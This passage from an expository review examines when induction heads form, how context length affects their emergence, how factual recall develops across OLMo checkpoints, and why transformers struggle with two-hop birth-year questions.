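For induction heads to form when 1 percent of tokens are repeats, about 89 percent of those repeats must be reliable. The requirement falls to 37 percent when 10 percent of tokens are repeats, and to 16 percent when 90 percent are. Reliability matters more than frequency. Induction heads formed when 10 percent of tokens were repeats and 90 percent of those were reliable, but not when 90 percent were repeats and 10 percent of those were reliable, although the number of repeated pairs was the same.

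This boundary does not apply directly to natural text. Aoyama and colleagues count about 17 percent of tokens in 64-token stretches of their web text as repeats, and about 7 percent of these as reliable. The formula would require 30 percent, yet models trained on this text did form induction heads. The generated text contained its controlled repeats only in the second half of each sequence, but correcting for this would not account for the difference. A more likely reason is that the generator gave all tokens the same chance of repeating reliably. In real text, the second half of a rare name may be almost certain to follow the first, while the word after "the" keeps changing, so an average over all tokens hides the reliable pairs.

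In another test with fully artificial text, the shape of the word distribution mattered only near the boundary, where induction heads formed only when a few tokens were very common, most were rare, and tokens fell into groups with similar successors. Natural language also has these properties.

### Longer contexts in theory and in practice

The equation seems to conflict with the theorem of Muşat and colleagues, in which the wait for an induction head grows with the square of the prompt length. The theorem measures the wait in gradient-flow time, which is proportional to the number of updates if the step size is small and fixed. Its gradient averages over all possible prompts, so the theorem does not give the wait in tokens. For a rough comparison, the table assumes a fixed number of prompts per update.

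| Effect of doubling the context | Theorem | Equation for web text |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | 4 times as many | 0.65 times as many |
| Tokens | 8 times as many | 1.3 times as many |

The two results trend in opposite directions when measured in updates. Measuring in tokens makes both trend upward, but this agreement is weak because longer sequences contain more tokens anyway.

The exponents are compatible because lengthening the context has different effects in the two settings. In the theorem, it adds more irrelevant pairs, while each prompt still has only one question to learn from. In language-model training, every position is a prediction task, so doubling the context doubles the number of predictions per update and provides more repeated phrases to learn from. The theorem also uses the exact gradient, which has no sampling noise, so extra examples per update could not speed up learning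 there.

The equation predicts that doubling the context length while halving the batch size, which keeps the number of tokens per update the same, lowers the number of updates needed for induction heads to form by about 16 percent. This may be because longer contexts contain more repetition. However, when Aoyama and colleagues varied only the share of text passages that contained repeated pairs, a larger share made the induction heads stronger but did not reliably make them form earlier.

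The harder search that the theorem describes may still matter in real training. In Zucchet and colleagues' controlled induction-head task, longer prompts delayed learning. Aoyama and colleagues also saw signs of a delay at the longest contexts they tried, up to 4,096 tokens. They suggest that the difficulty of finding the right token dominates once more data per update stops helping, but they did not test this. A fair test of the theorem would add irrelevant text while keeping the number of predictions and the amount of repetition fixed.

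### Facts across training checkpoints

Checkpoints of public models also show how factual recall develops. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) examines OLMo-7B at 40 checkpoints between 20 and 838 billion tokens, as well as the final model. For questions whose answer is a name, the model ranked the right name among its ten most likely answers fairly early but took longer to rank it first. This resembles the order in Nichani and colleagues' theorem, in which a model first learns which answers fit the relation and then which one fits the subject. But ten names are a small fraction of all possible names, so the model may have been using the subject from the start.

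The evidence on frequency is clearer. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds in OLMo checkpoints that the more often a fact appears in the training text, the more likely the model is to recall it. This relationship appears early in training and strengthens later. It agrees with the equations of factual recall, in which the weights for a subject grow at a rate proportional to its frequency. Frequent facts may also be easier to recall for other reasons, such as appearing in more varied wording, and observation alone cannot rule these reasons out.

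Pretrained language models learn facts less steadily than the models in the theorems. *LMEnt* (2025) compares which facts a model knows at intervals of 20,000 training steps and finds that it keeps forgetting some while learning others. It forgot some facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times within an interval and learned some that had appeared at most ten times. The simplified models of factual recall leave out such forgetting. Learning new facts may disrupt the model's memory of old ones, as it did in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments.

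More abstract skills can appear much later than copying. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tests checkpoints of two OLMo-2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on prompts with labelled examples. When some labels recurred in the prompt, both models already tended to copy a recurring label at the first checkpoint tested, which was after 21 billion training tokens for the smaller model and 42 billion for the larger. Removing 16 heads that respond to repeated tokens eliminated this preference. When every label occurred only once, a model had to identify the right one by the class of its example. The larger model could do this with 67 percent accuracy by 630 billion tokens, while the smaller model had not learned it after 4 trillion.

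Public checkpoints often begin too late to show the earliest stages of training. The first one for OLMo-2 1B comes after about 3 billion tokens, when induction heads have probably already formed. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) therefore repeats the start of this model's training and tests the model on comparing two entities, for example deciding which of two countries is larger. Within the first 1,000 steps, before the first public checkpoint, the model was basing its answers on how frequent each entity was. Anyone using only the public checkpoints could mistake this early shortcut for the model's starting point.

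### Two hops after a trillion tokens

The birth-year test mentioned earlier, from Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, shows how little two-hop skill ordinary training can produce. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters on at least a trillion tokens of filtered and partly rewritten web text. Sixteen were transformers, and the rest were recurrent models that compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory.

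Each test prompt states the birth years of three people. For each of three other people, it only names someone from the first group who was born in the same year. The model must immediately give the birth year of someone in the second group. Choosing at random among the three years is right 33.3 percent of the time. Since both premises are in the prompt, the model does not need a second stored copy of a fact, although it may need one when it combines facts from memory.

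| Test | 8-billion-parameter transformers | Smaller transformers |
|---|---|---|
| One hop, no background text | At least 99.1% | At least 99.1% |
| One hop, 500 background tokens | At least 99.5% | At least 99.5% |
| Two hops, no background text | About 50% | Within 5 points of 33.3% |
| Two hops, 500 background tokens | Most of the advantage over guessing disappears | Near guessing |

The recurrent models also stayed within 5 points of guessing on the two-hop questions without background text, even at 8 billion parameters. On one-hop questions, the transformers could still find a stated birth year among 500 tokens of unrelated text, so their difficulty was in combining the two lookups.

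A model could reach 50 percent accuracy either by making both lookups on a quarter of the questions and guessing on the rest, or by ruling out only one of the three years and guessing between the other two. Examining the attention patterns, as Guo and colleagues did in their small transformer, could help distinguish these cases. The 8-billion-parameter models lost accuracy when background text was added, which suggests that whatever they had learned was fragile.

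All the model sizes used the same training text, so the results suggest that size helps. They do not show how large a model must be to solve the task reliably, or whether different text would help more. Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple two-hop examples early in training, but none of the 64 runs tested this. The best support for this recommendation comes from controlled experiments. In an earlier part of the same series, transformers with fewer than 100 million parameters learned multi-hop lookups from artificial data designed to teach them, and Llama-2-7B stopped guessing on two-hop questions after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples.
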